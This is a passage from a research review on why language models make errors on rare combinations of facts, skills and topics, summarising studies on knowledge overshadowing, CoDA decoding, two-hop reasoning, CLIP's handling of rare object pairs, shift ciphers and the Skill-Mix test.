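| Pythia 160M | 46.6 | 74.2 | 92.6 | 95.8 | 77.3 |
| Pythia 1B | 38.9 | 80.3 | 94.7 | 99.5 | 78.4 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 63.4 | 85.1 | 87.0 | 92.7 | 82.1 |
| Phi-2 2.8B | 72.5 | 88.9 | 94.5 | 99.0 | 88.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 78.5 | 86.2 | 96.3 | 100.0 | 90.3 |

Popularity has an obvious effect in every row, but the effect of model size is small. The Pythia models share a design, and the largest one here has 17.5 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its average is only 4.8 points higher and its rate at 100:1 is lower. Phi-2 and the largest Pythia model are the same size and differ by 6.6 points, so differences between model families could account for much of the apparent effect of size.

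In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on similar random sequences and measured the overshadowing rate after every pass through the data. The rate often climbed to nearly 100% and later fell to 0%. Larger models started to overshadow earlier but also recovered sooner.

Huang and colleagues explain this by noting that most of the loss early in training comes from the common statements, because there are more of them, so training mainly improves the model's answers to those. Once the model knows them, the rare statements account for most of the remaining loss, and training starts to correct the model's errors on them. If so, a larger model can look worse or better depending on when training stops. This explanation may not settle the disagreement, because the 2025 paper on the law also describes training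 its models until they converged.

Recovery took longer when the dataset was larger. Huang and colleagues suggest that pretraining on trillions of varied tokens ends before a model has recovered from every such error, which would explain why finished models still make them. Their test prompts came from the training data, though, so recovery means only that the model learned the rare pairings it saw, and the experiments did not test pairings that never appeared.

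Evidence from other kinds of study is also divided. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes tasks on which larger models do worse because a wrong answer is more probable as text than the right one, but *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites work in which accuracy on rare facts rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. The claim that larger models overshadow more is therefore unproven, even for models of up to 13 billion parameters.

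### Subtracting the common answer

If a model gives nearly the same answer with and without the word "singer", that word is probably overshadowed. CoDA, a method from the 2025 paper, uses this idea to correct the answer without retraining the model. The name stands for contrastive decoding to amplify overshadowed knowledge. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the full prompt, and again with one word masked. Repeat this for other words as needed.
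2. Keep only the next-word candidates that are at least 1% as probable as the top candidate.
3. Score each masked word. The score combines two signals: how much more probable some candidates become once the word is gone, and whether other candidates appear only when the word is present. Use it to pick out the overshadowed word.
4. For each candidate, subtract its log probability under the masked prompt from its log probability under the full prompt, and choose the candidate with the highest result.

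Candidates that appear only with the full prompt have no probability under the masked prompt to subtract. For these, CoDA subtracts a substitute value taken from the candidates that masking made more probable.

With invented probabilities, the North Korean example might look like this:

| Candidate | Full prompt | "singer" masked | Difference in log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader's name | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.18 |
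| A singer's name | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1.61 |

Ordinary decoding picks the leader's name because it is ten times as probable as the singer's. CoDA picks the singer's name because the word "singer" made it five times as probable. Without the 1% cut-off, CoDA could pick a nonsense word whose probability rose from one in a billion to one in a million.

Zhang and colleagues tested CoDA on Mistral 7B and on the chat version of Llama 2 7B. In MemoTrap, the model has to finish a proverb with an unusual word that the prompt specifies. In NQ-Swap, it has to answer from a passage in which the researchers have replaced the true answer with another name. The other two tests come from their own overshadowing data. The figures are percentages of exactly correct answers:

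| Test | Llama 2, ordinary | Llama 2, CoDA | Mistral, ordinary | Mistral, CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemoTrap proverbs | 28.8 | 41.9 | 31.3 | 42.5 |
| NQ-Swap | 8.5 | 26.8 | 12.6 | 27.7 |
| Dates of invented events | 41.4 | 65.0 | 39.5 | 61.2 |
| Random sequences | 20.8 | 46.8 | 21.6 | 49.5 |

The gains are large, but the models still got more than half of the answers wrong on every test except the one about dates. Prompting alone helped less. Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy on NQ-Swap but slightly lowered it on the date test. In the 2024 paper, repeating the rarer condition in the prompt reduced the error in some settings and increased it in others.

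CoDA needs the model's word probabilities, so an ordinary user of a commercial chatbot cannot apply it. It is also unclear how CoDA would handle an essay. With the prompt about explaining maritime salvage law to a sourdough baker, it would favour words made more likely by the mention of the baker, such as "flour", whether or not they helped to explain the law.

### When a sentence pattern belongs to one subject

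A model may associate a subject with the grammar of sentences about it, as well as with their words. "Where is Paris located?" has the pattern adverb, verb, name, verb. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* that a model can still answer "France" to a nonsense question with the same pattern, such as "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" In rare combinations, a familiar pattern could mislead the model when it appears with a different subject than usual.

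To test this, the researchers took pairs, such as a place and its country, from a database built on Wikipedia. The pairs covered four subject areas: places, people, organizations and creative works. The researchers wrote sentences that linked each pair in deliberately neutral terms, such as "a fundamental association", and gave each type of relation its own grammatical pattern. They then fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2 on 21,606 examples and tested whether the models could supply the second half of a pair, either in the pattern from training or in one from another subject area.

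They also varied the wording. Some versions replaced key words with synonyms or antonyms, some used random words of the right grammatical type, and some paraphrased the sentence with a new structure. The table gives the share of correct answers for the instruction-tuned models, with the usual pattern before the arrow and another subject's pattern after it:

| Wording | OLMo-2 1B | OLMo-2 7B | OLMo-2 13B |
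|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

Accuracy fell by about half when the sentence pattern came from another subject area, and the largest model did no better than the smallest. Within the usual pattern, antonyms barely changed accuracy, although they reversed the meaning of the sentence. The models evidently relied more on the sentence's form than on its meaning.

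But the neutral wording makes the drop harder to interpret. If a sentence states only that a place has an established relationship with something, the place's country is one of several reasonable answers. The pattern was the main clue to which relation the question was about, so a model that followed it was using real information. In ordinary prompts, words such as "country" or "genre" identify the relation directly.

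Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same effect in finished models, using two tasks from a public instruction dataset. Sentiment140 asks whether a tweet is positive or negative, and E-SNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another. The figures are for the versions with synonyms:

| Model | Sentiment140 | E-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.85 → 0.48 | 0.61 → 0.46 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.84 → 0.81 |
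| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 → 0.44 | 0.53 → 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 → 0.36 | 0.44 → 0.21 |

The researchers did not know which patterns each model had learned with which task, so they counted a pattern as familiar if the model answered correctly with its original wording, and as foreign if it did not. This makes some drop in accuracy on foreign patterns almost inevitable, because a model that fails on one wording will probably also fail on a close synonym. OLMo-2 was the only model known to have trained on both tasks, so Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative. Llama-4-Maverick showed almost no drop with synonyms, but on Sentiment140 its accuracy with antonyms fell from 0.67 to 0.22. The evidence that finished models depend on grammar in this way is therefore much weaker than the evidence that fine-tuning can teach them to.

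### Seeing two things together is not enough

Even when two things appear together in training, a model may learn only that one tends to follow the other. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) demonstrated this in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* with 20 invented countries, each with a capital famous for an animal. For example, the capital of Andoria was Copperton, which was famous for its lion.

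They taught these facts in two ways. The narrative text stated each fact directly, in ten different wordings. The referencing text gave only indirect clues. For example, it might list three cities and a colour for each, with green for Copperton, and then state that the capital of Andoria is green. Copperton appeared with Andoria no more often than the other two cities did, so the model could not learn that Copperton is the capital just from which names appeared together.

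After training on the narrative text, models gave "Copperton" about the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is" as after "The capital city of Andoria is not". They had learned an association between the words but not the fact. The results for Llama 3 8B show how much this matters (in % correct):

| Test | Narrative text | Referencing text |
|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 100 | 100 |
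| Multiple choice | 58.2 | 98.8 |
| Reversed question ("Which city is famous for its lion?") | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| Comparison using common sense | 65.0 | 84.0 |
| Two facts combined | 38.8 | 92.5 |

The last row is the most relevant to combined topics. To say which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for, the model had to recall that the capital is Copperton and that Copperton is famous for the lion. Its answers to the simple questions suggest that it knew both facts equally well after either kind of training, but it could combine them reliably only after training on the referencing text. Llama 3 70B did no better with the narrative text, scoring 35.0%, though the researchers trained it with a method that adjusts fewer parameters.

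Zhang, Li and Wu also undid the training in one part of the network at a time and found that the word associations depended mainly on the middle layers, while the usable facts depended on the lowest third. When they reset the upper two-thirds and trained on the narrative text again, accuracy on combined facts rose from 38.8% to 51.2%.

The referencing text also helped with real facts, taken from recent changes to Wikipedia. Accuracy on questions that combined several facts was 74.6% with the referencing text and 61.3% with direct statements. The way a document links two topics therefore matters, and counts of shared documents don't measure it.

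### Facts from separate documents

A more direct test is whether a model can combine facts that it never saw together. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) used facts about invented people and cities. One training document might state that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The combined question was where Russ's spouse was born. For 450 such pairs of facts, the training data included the combined question and its answer, so the model could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, the training data contained only the separate facts, and the model was tested on the combined questions.

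The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. The models learned the individual facts, and they answered most of the combined questions correctly when they could first write out that Russ is married to Hay. When they had to answer immediately, all four performed no better than chance. Further experiments, mostly on Llama 3 8B, changed where the facts came from:

| Source of the two facts | Written reasoning | Result |
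|---|---|---|
| Separate training documents, both invented | Yes | High accuracy |
| Separate training documents, both invented | No | Chance |
| Same training document, both invented | No | Above chance |
| Same prompt, with no fine-tuning | No | Above chance |
| One invented, one known from pretraining | No | About 20% |

The same-document result may not involve any combining. If Russ, Hay and Showing always appear together, the model can learn to go straight from Russ to Showing, which would be another case of word association.

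The result in the last row is harder to dismiss. The researchers trained the model on invented facts, such as that a made-up person's favourite programming language was Scala, and then asked who had created that person's favourite language. No training text linked the person to the creator, so the model had to combine the two facts internally to answer. It recalled the invented facts almost perfectly and the real ones about 65% of the time, so it could be expected to score at most about 65% on the combined questions, but it scored less than a third of that.

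Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model fails at the middle link. In training, it learns to produce "Hay" as an answer and, separately, to respond to "Hay" in a question. The internal signal for producing the name may not work in place of reading the name in a question. Writing the name down solves this, because the model then reads it like any other word. The researchers also tried storing the first fact in earlier layers than the second and training a middle layer to represent the missing name, but neither helped.

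These failures conflict with the 92.5% result in the experiment on invented countries, where the model also answered without written reasoning. The form of the training text is a likely reason, since Balesni and colleagues taught their facts as direct questions and answers. But they also used far more facts and a different test, so the comparison doesn't show which difference is responsible.

The effect of written reasoning is probably the most important result for users. A model trained on separate documents about salvage law and bread is much more likely to connect the two topics if it first writes down what the law requires and what a baker already knows.

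### From invented facts to real topics

Random sequences can isolate a cause, but they remove almost everything that could help a model with a rare pairing. Training data that includes little about North Korean singers still includes a great deal about singers in other countries. In Misra and Mahowald's grammar experiments, models learned much of a missing construction from related ones, but a random token isn't related to any other token. Error rates were lower on readable text. At a ratio of 10:1, Llama 2 7B showed overshadowing 78.5% of the time on random sequences and 45.7% of the time on the dates of invented events.

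Fine-tuning on invented facts has a different drawback, because the model learns them late and from a few repetitive sentences, whereas it learned about bread and shipping from many documents during pretraining. The 20% result for one invented fact and one real one shows that this difference can matter. The method also doesn't work for the sourdough prompt, which combines two real subjects, because researchers can't be sure that the training data never linked them.

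None of these experiments included the flagship models of late 2026. The strongest model in the two-hop and grammar studies was GPT-4o, and Shaib and colleagues tested no reasoning models. More recent evidence is observational. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which includes tests of Qwen3.5 models, examines questions on which sources give two different accounts. The more unequal the number of web documents supporting each account, the more often models recalled only the dominant one. Overshadowing would predict this, but the researchers estimated the counts from a web collection and could not change them.

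Nearly all the training experiments also score a single short answer, while explaining one subject through another takes several paragraphs. A longer reply gives the model room to write down the links it needs, but it also gives errors more time to build up. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports that, among Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones made more accurate claims at the start of a response but lost accuracy faster as it went on. A model could therefore connect the baker to salvage law correctly in its first paragraph and lose the connection later.

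## Accuracy compared with counts in the training data

Researchers who cannot retrain a large model can count how often things occur in its training data and check whether the model makes more errors on the rare ones. This lets them study real subjects instead of invented countries and random tokens. But they do not control which pairings are rare, so the errors may come from something else that rare pairings have in common. The most direct results on pairings come from models that identify objects in pictures. Studies of text models have mostly counted facts, names and tasks.

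### Rare pairs of objects in pictures

CLIP is a pair of neural networks trained on captioned images to turn a picture and its caption into similar lists of numbers. To identify an object, it compares the picture with a phrase for each possible label, such as "a photo of a microphone", and picks the label whose phrase is closest.

Qu and Xie calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of word pairs in the captions of LAION-400M, the open collection of 400 million captioned images used to train their CLIP models. They chose 200,000 pairs, each with an object for CLIP to identify and a second word. The two words in some pairs never appeared in the same caption. For each pair, a language model wrote a one-sentence scene and an image generator drew it. CLIP correctly identified a music speaker with a cable wrapped around it, but it labelled one with butter melting on it as a joystick.

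The PMI was −19.1 for the cable and −23.8 for the butter. Both values are far below zero because Qu and Xie divided their counts by the size of the vocabulary instead of the number of captions. This lowers all the values by about the same amount, so the order of the pairs is still meaningful, but zero no longer marks the level expected by chance.

Accuracy rose with PMI in almost a straight line (r = 0.97, where 1 is a perfect line). It was 14 percentage points higher for the 5% of images with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest. When Qu and Xie averaged PMI over all word pairs in a caption, the correlation was 0.99 and the gap was 18 points. These correlations must describe averages over groups of images, because CLIP's answer for a single image is either right or wrong. PMI therefore predicts the trend across many pairs much better than the result for any one image.

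Image generators may draw unusual pairs badly, which could also explain some of the errors. Qu and Xie largely avoided this problem in a second test, which used real photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. They pasted an image of another object at a random place in each photograph, covering at most a tenth of it. CLIP was still less accurate at naming the main object when the pasted one rarely appeared with it in captions (r = 0.75, with a gap of 10 points).

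CLIP may be using the accompanying object as a clue. A picture is more likely to include a speaker if it includes a cable, and less likely if it includes butter. Using such clues will usually make a model more accurate, but it will make the model less accurate when the pairing is unusual, much as in knowledge overshadowing.

The gap was 14.8 points for the smallest of four CLIP models and only slightly smaller, 13.4 points, for the largest. Fine-tuning on photographs with pasted objects reduced the gap on new photographs of this kind from 10 points to 1. But on the generated scenes, it helped barely more than fine-tuning on unedited photographs. The model may have learned to ignore pasted objects without getting better at recognising objects in unusual combinations.

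Qu and Xie also tested LLaVA-1.5, which combines CLIP with a language model of 7 billion parameters to answer questions about pictures. Here they averaged the PMI of all the word pairs in the question and its correct answer:

| Questions | Correlation with PMI | Accuracy gap (points) | Gap with the smallest and largest CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA (reading text in pictures) | 0.70 | 15 | 16.1 and 15.3 |
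| VQAv2, open-ended | 0.62 | 15 | 15.8 and 14.0 |
| VQAv2, yes or no | 0.80 | 4 | 3.8 and 3.1 |

These results are harder to interpret than those for CLIP alone. Because the calculation includes the answer, a high PMI may simply mean that the answer is easy to guess. If someone asks what a dog is chasing, "ball" is a good guess even without the picture.

LLaVA was also more likely to answer "yes" when the words in a question often appeared together (r = 0.77). Qu and Xie interpret this as a bias towards "yes" regardless of the picture. But the correlation includes only questions whose correct answer was "yes", so it could equally mean that LLaVA interpreted those pictures more accurately.

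### New combinations of everyday objects

Another study of CLIP had more encouraging results. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested 11 CLIP models on two collections of everyday photographs. The models had to match captions to photographs and photographs to captions, and they succeeded if the right match was among their top ten choices. For each model, the researchers separated out the scenes whose objects had each appeared in its training data, but never all together.

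When searching for photographs, the models did about as well on these new combinations as on familiar ones. When searching for captions, they did slightly worse. The frequency of the individual objects predicted success on the new combinations. To combine the frequencies f₁ to fₙ of the n objects in a scene, Wiedemer and colleagues used the geometric mean:

average frequency = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(1/n)

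If one object appears in a million training images and another in 100, the geometric mean of the two counts is 10,000, whereas the ordinary average is about 500,000. One rare object therefore lowers the geometric mean a great deal. This makes sense if the model has to recognise each object separately, because its chance of recognising both is then the product of the separate chances.

This does not necessarily conflict with Qu and Xie's finding that the pairing itself matters, because Wiedemer and colleagues counted a scene as new if its complete set of objects was new. A photograph of a dog, a frisbee, a bench and a pram could count as new even if every pair of those objects appeared thousands of times in the training data. By this standard, 89% to 98% of the test items were new when the models had to find captions. Wiedemer and colleagues leave the frequency of pairs within a scene to later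 work.

The retrieval task may also make unusual combinations easier. If only one photograph in a collection shows a muffin on a rifle, a model can find it by looking for either object. The two studies are therefore compatible. Knowing the individual parts well may be enough for most everyday scenes, while rare pairings reduce accuracy further.

### Counts in text

These results may not carry over to text, because CLIP is an image model. It has to identify objects from pixels, and an unusual pairing of objects can cause errors at that step. The sourdough prompt states both topics, so a language model only has to connect them, which these tests of CLIP do not measure.

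*Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) traces a model's writing about different cultures to training documents that mention a culture and a symbol together. It covers only OLMo-7B because few capable text models have public training data.

The clearest text results on pairs concern facts. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied about 25 types of fact, such as which instrument a musician plays. They examined when a model stores such a relation in a simple form, where one fixed multiplication and addition turns the model's internal numbers for "Miles Davis" into those for "trumpet", and those for "Cat Stevens" into those for "guitar". They scored each relation by how often they could use this calculation to change the model's answer, for instance to make it state that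 Miles Davis plays the guitar.

The score rose with the average number of training passages that contained both the subject and the answer (r = 0.82). It correlated less strongly with the frequency of the subject (0.66) or the answer (0.59). OLMo-7B consistently had the simple form for relations whose subjects and answers had appeared together at least 1,000 times on average, regardless of when in training they reached that number. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J, another open model, and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B.

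Joint occurrences therefore also matter for text models, at least for facts. But a model can answer correctly without storing a relation in this form, so it may still succeed when a relation falls below the threshold. Merullo and colleagues also averaged over whole relations, so their results don't show what happens to any single rare pair.

Most subjects in a training set are far too rare to reach such thresholds. *LMEnt* (2025) provides a training text with labels for 7.3 million entities, such as people and places, so that researchers can sort questions by how many passages mention both the subject and the answer. Only about 154,000 of those entities, or 2%, have more than 100 hyperlinks pointing to them in the text.

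Models can partly make up for low counts by drawing on related material. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compares OLMo's recall of facts in 12 languages with how often each fact appears in Dolma, the text it was trained on. OLMo was more likely to recall common facts correctly than rare ones, and this pattern appeared early in training. Dolma is mostly English, so in languages with non-Latin scripts most facts appear very few times or not at all. OLMo still recalled many rare facts in various languages, mainly because it had learned them in another language.

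Pairs of adjectives are a more direct test of unseen combinations. English speakers prefer "big black box" to "black big box", and *Black Big Boxes* (2024) examines whether models prefer the usual order even for adjectives they have not yet seen together. By the end of training, only 39 of the 9,396 test pairs were still unseen, too few to study, so the researchers also tested the models at earlier stages. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), a thesis that includes a version of this study, reports that accuracy on unseen pairs peaked at about 85%, compared with 50% for guessing between the two orders.

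Models may succeed on new pairs by copying what they learned from the most similar pair. *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025) tests this idea with simple programs that copy in this way. The task was to judge what follows from an adjective and a noun together, such as whether a fake watch is still a watch. The programs did well when they could memorise the pairs but poorly on pairs that never occur in a large collection of text, so copying, at least in this simple form, is probably not enough to explain success on new pairs.

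### Improbable tasks and improbable answers

An older line of research measures the effect of rarity on tasks that have one correct answer. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued in *Embers of Autoregression* that language models carry over tendencies from next-word prediction into tasks where probability should not matter. Their best-known example is the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". Internet forums often use a shift of 13, called rot-13, to hide spoilers.

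GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when McCoy and colleagues gave it the sentence in rot-13. When they encoded the same sentence with a shift of 12, GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Both ciphers shift each letter by a fixed number of places, but rot-13 is more than 100 times as common in web text.

The researchers also varied the probability of the sentences. They took 100 sentences from a news site and replaced some words with less likely ones of the same length. They then shuffled the words of the altered sentences to make a set of very improbable ones. GPT-4 showed the following differences:

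| Task | More probable version | Less probable version |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | Ordinary sentence as the answer: 51% | Improbable answer: 13% |
| Reverse the order of words | Ordinary sentence as the answer: 97% | Improbable answer: 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Most common variant: 42% | Rare variant: 23% |
| Encode in rot-13 | Ordinary sentence as the input: 21% | Improbable input: 11% |

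McCoy and colleagues explain the effect of improbable answers with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first term on the right measures how well an answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how common that answer is as ordinary text. Suppose a model understands the cipher imperfectly and gives the true sentence a fit of 0.9 and a wrong sentence a fit of 0.1. If the wrong sentence is 20 times as common, multiplying the terms gives it a score of 2, compared with 0.9 for the true sentence, so the wrong sentence is the more probable answer. A perfect decoder would give the wrong sentence a fit of zero, so that sentence's frequency would not matter. The rule describes the problem that models are trained to solve, and therefore the errors to expect. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that models calculate these two terms.

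A sentence that links salvage law with sourdough is also improbable, so a model with the same bias might write more ordinary sentences about law or baking instead. But the evidence from ciphers applies only indirectly to combined topics, because a coded message has a single correct answer. Many explanations can be correct, and some good ones may consist of fairly ordinary sentences.

The GPT-4 results are now mainly of historical interest. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, an OpenAI model that writes hidden reasoning before it answers. On shift ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also wrote longer reasoning when the answer was improbable.

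In the first tests of o1, the effect of task rarity on accuracy nearly disappeared. For example, o1 scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% on the much rarer task of using the second letters. Scores this high leave little room for a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. With less probable sentences, it was also better at decoding text shifted by 13 letters than by 12. Even on the acronyms, it used far more reasoning for the rare version.

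It is not yet clear how far this pattern persists in the reasoning models of late 2026. A model that can run code could decode any shift cipher with a short program, and McCoy and colleagues suggest this kind of tool as a possible remedy, but no such program exists for a task like explaining salvage law to a baker.

### When rare also means hard

The main weakness of comparing errors with counts is that rare things may be harder for other reasons. In the adjective study, accuracy on pairs the models had not yet seen fell as training went on, even though the models had read more text. This is probably because the set of unseen pairs had changed. Ordinary pairs turn up sooner or later, so those still missing late in training are likely to be odd ones whose natural order is less clear.

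PMI deals with one part of this problem, because it separates pairs that are rarely combined from pairs whose members are just uncommon. Qu and Xie's smoothing makes their result somewhat more convincing. Because they add 1 to every pair count, the unseen pairs with the lowest PMI are those with the most common members. Models usually recognise common objects more easily, so unfamiliar members are unlikely to explain the low accuracy on these pairs.

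But PMI does not measure how hard two topics are to combine. Salvage law and sourdough have few ideas in common, which partly explains both why few texts cover the two together and why it is hard to explain one through the other. A low PMI would therefore predict poor answers here even if the lack of such texts in the training data had no effect of its own.

Matched tasks keep the difficulty the same and change only the frequency in the training data. The shift ciphers are an attempt at this, but the match is imperfect. The alphabet has 26 letters, so moving 13 places forwards or backwards gives the same result. A model that shifts in the wrong direction will still decode rot-13 correctly but will fail with a shift of 2 or 12.

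He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, found a closer match by stating the same fact in two directions. If Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, then Raul has a sibling named Diego. The researchers counted how often each name appears in Dolma and chose pairs in which one name appeared at least 100,000 times and the other fewer than 1,000. They then asked OLMo2-32B whether each statement was true, using up to 36 combinations of alternative names, and gave it credit if it agreed at least once. The table shows how often it did so for pairs recorded with the common name first:

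| Relation | Common name first | Rare name first |
|---|---|---|
| Married to | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| Sibling of | 78.6% | 67.5% |
| Twinned with (towns) | 17.6% | 11.0% |
| Borders with | 14.7% | 14.1% |

The last difference was not statistically significant. When both names were common, their order made no significant difference for any relation. He and colleagues suggest that well-known names more often come first in ordinary sentences, so the model is trained more on facts in that order.

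Both versions involve the same two names and the same fact, so neither an obscure name nor a difficult fact can explain the difference. However, every statement in this comparison was true, so a model that was more willing to agree with statements that begin with a famous name would produce the same table. The test also keeps the pair constant, so it shows the effect of word order and how common each name is, not of how rarely the two names appear together.

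High accuracy on common pairs doesn't necessarily show that a model can combine facts. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) recommends that tests of this ability leave out questions whose subject and answer often appear together, because the model might get these right from the association alone. Accuracy could therefore rise with the number of joint occurrences even if the model were no better at combining facts for common pairs than for rare ones.

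A different explanation for hard pairs involves the way a model represents them internally. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, predicted which combinations a model would get wrong without running it on those combinations and without using training counts. A model represents more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so some concepts have to share directions. If two concepts in a prompt point in similar directions, the model may confuse them. Lu and colleagues measure this with a score called compositional interference:

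CI = the largest value, over all features i, of (1/n) × Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|

Here n is the number of internal features involved in the combination, aᵢ is the direction of feature i, and the sum runs over all the other features. If two features are at right angles, the cosine and CI are both 0. If they are 30 degrees apart, the cosine is 0.87 and CI is 0.43. Higher CI predicted more errors in small models trained on artificial commands, and in larger language models that had to combine facts or recall them in different languages.

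This result could mean that some pairs are hard because of where a model happens to place them, regardless of how often they occur. But placement and rarity may be connected. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models gave features that often occur together separate directions, while features that rarely occur together interfered with each other. Confusing two things that never appear together adds little to a model's training loss. Interference could therefore be one way rarity causes errors.

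Testing this on topics would require training counts and internal measurements from the same open model. For comparison, researchers could also ask people who know both subjects to explain salvage law to a baker and to a ship's captain. If their explanations for the baker were worse by as much as the model's, researchers would not need the training data to explain the difference.

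## Tests built from random combinations of skills and topics

Researchers can test a model on unfamiliar combinations without knowing exactly what is in its training data. They draw skills and topics at random from lists so long that the data is unlikely to contain most of the combinations. Skill-Mix, a writing test from 2023, works this way, and GPT-4 did well enough on it to suggest that it could combine skills in ways that were not in its training data. But a text can pass Skill-Mix while using its skills mostly separately, and models have had more trouble when they must apply one skill to the result of another.

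### How Skill-Mix works

*SKILL-MIX* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) starts with 101 language skills and 100 topics. The skills include metaphor, the red herring (an irrelevant point that distracts from a question) and modus ponens (an argument of the form "if P then Q; P; therefore Q"). Every skill has a Wikipedia entry or listing, so any current model was probably trained on text about it. The topics, such as sewing, duelling and beekeeping, are fairly rare in text but not obscure.

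The test has four steps:

1. Draw k skills and one topic at random.
2. Give the model a definition and an example of each skill, and request a short text on the topic that shows all k skills.
3. Tell the model to improve its answer and keep it to k − 1 sentences.
4. Have a language model grade the result, with one point for each skill and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length.

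One random draw combined the topic of duelling with metaphor, self-serving bias, everyday physics and the statistical syllogism (reasoning from what is usually true to a particular case). GPT-4 wrote a boast in which a duellist called his victory "as certain as an object's fall to the ground". He said he was nimble, like most duellists of his reputation, and that only uneven ground could defeat him. The text was one sentence over the limit, which GPT-4 corrected when told to recheck. The task is also hard for people, and the researchers took over seven minutes on average to answer a question with four skills.

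For each combination, a model wrote three texts. GPT-4 graded each text three times, and a majority vote of those gradings decided each point. A combination counted as a success if at least one of the three texts earned full marks, so the scores are higher than a user would see from a single attempt.

Some models earned points by naming a skill instead of using it, for example by writing that a duellist "introduced a red herring". Yu and colleagues therefore also calculated strict scores, which give no points for a skill that the text names and leave out the 17 skills most common in web text. The table shows the percentage of combinations with full marks, with the original score before the slash and the strict score after it:

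| Model | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94 / 95 | 68 / 66 | 52 / 48 | 36 / 12 | 29 / 8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53 / 40 | 20 / 4 | 8 / 0 | 4 / 0 | – |
| Falcon 180B | 27 / 20 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 0 | – | – |
| Llama 2 70B | 28 / 22 | 2 / 0 | 0 / 0 | – | – |
| Llama 2 13B | 22 / 6 | 5 / 0 | 2 / 0 | – | – |
| Llama 2 7B | 5 / 3 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | – | – |

GPT-4's failures were often near misses. With five skills, it earned full marks on only 12% of the strict combinations, but its best texts showed 79% of the required skills on average, or about four of the five.

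Without GPT-4, these tests would have suggested that language models cannot combine four skills, which is a reason for caution about the experiments on small models later in this section. Size alone does not explain the scores. Falcon has more than twice as many parameters as the largest Llama 2 model and ranked above it on a popular leaderboard, but did no better here. Yu and colleagues suspect that the developers of some open models trained them on material resembling the leaderboard's tests, at the expense of general writing ability.

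### Counting the combinations a model could have read

There are 75,287,520 ways to choose five skills from 100. Pairing each set with one of 100 topics gives about 7.5 billion combinations. Training sets are also enormous, so this number alone does not prove that most combinations are missing from the data. Yu and colleagues therefore had to estimate how many the data could contain.

They used RedPajama, an open collection of 1.2 trillion tokens that imitates the training data of an early Llama model. They sampled passages of three sentences and had GPT-4 judge whether each passage showed a particular skill or concerned a particular topic. Without the 17 common skills, the average skill appeared in at most 1.44% of passages and the average topic in at most 0.22%. The collection has fewer than 50 billion sentences. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of passages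 for each combination of five skills and a topic is at most

0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50,000,000,000 ≈ 0.07

The training text can therefore contain at most about 7% of the combinations, and GPT-4 succeeded on 12%. Even if it succeeded on every combination in that text, the other 5 percentage points, or about two-fifths of its successes, must have come from combinations that were not in it. Yu and colleagues more cautiously claim that at least a third of the successes were on new combinations.

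With six skills the limit falls to about 0.1%, because each additional skill multiplies it by 0.0144. GPT-4 succeeded on 8% of these combinations, so nearly all of its successes should have been new.

Yu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is more than a "stochastic parrot", critics' term for a system that only recombines patterns from its training text. They admit that it is unclear what going beyond this would mean, and for their test they define it as correctly using combinations of skills and topics that the model had not seen in training.

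### How well the argument holds up

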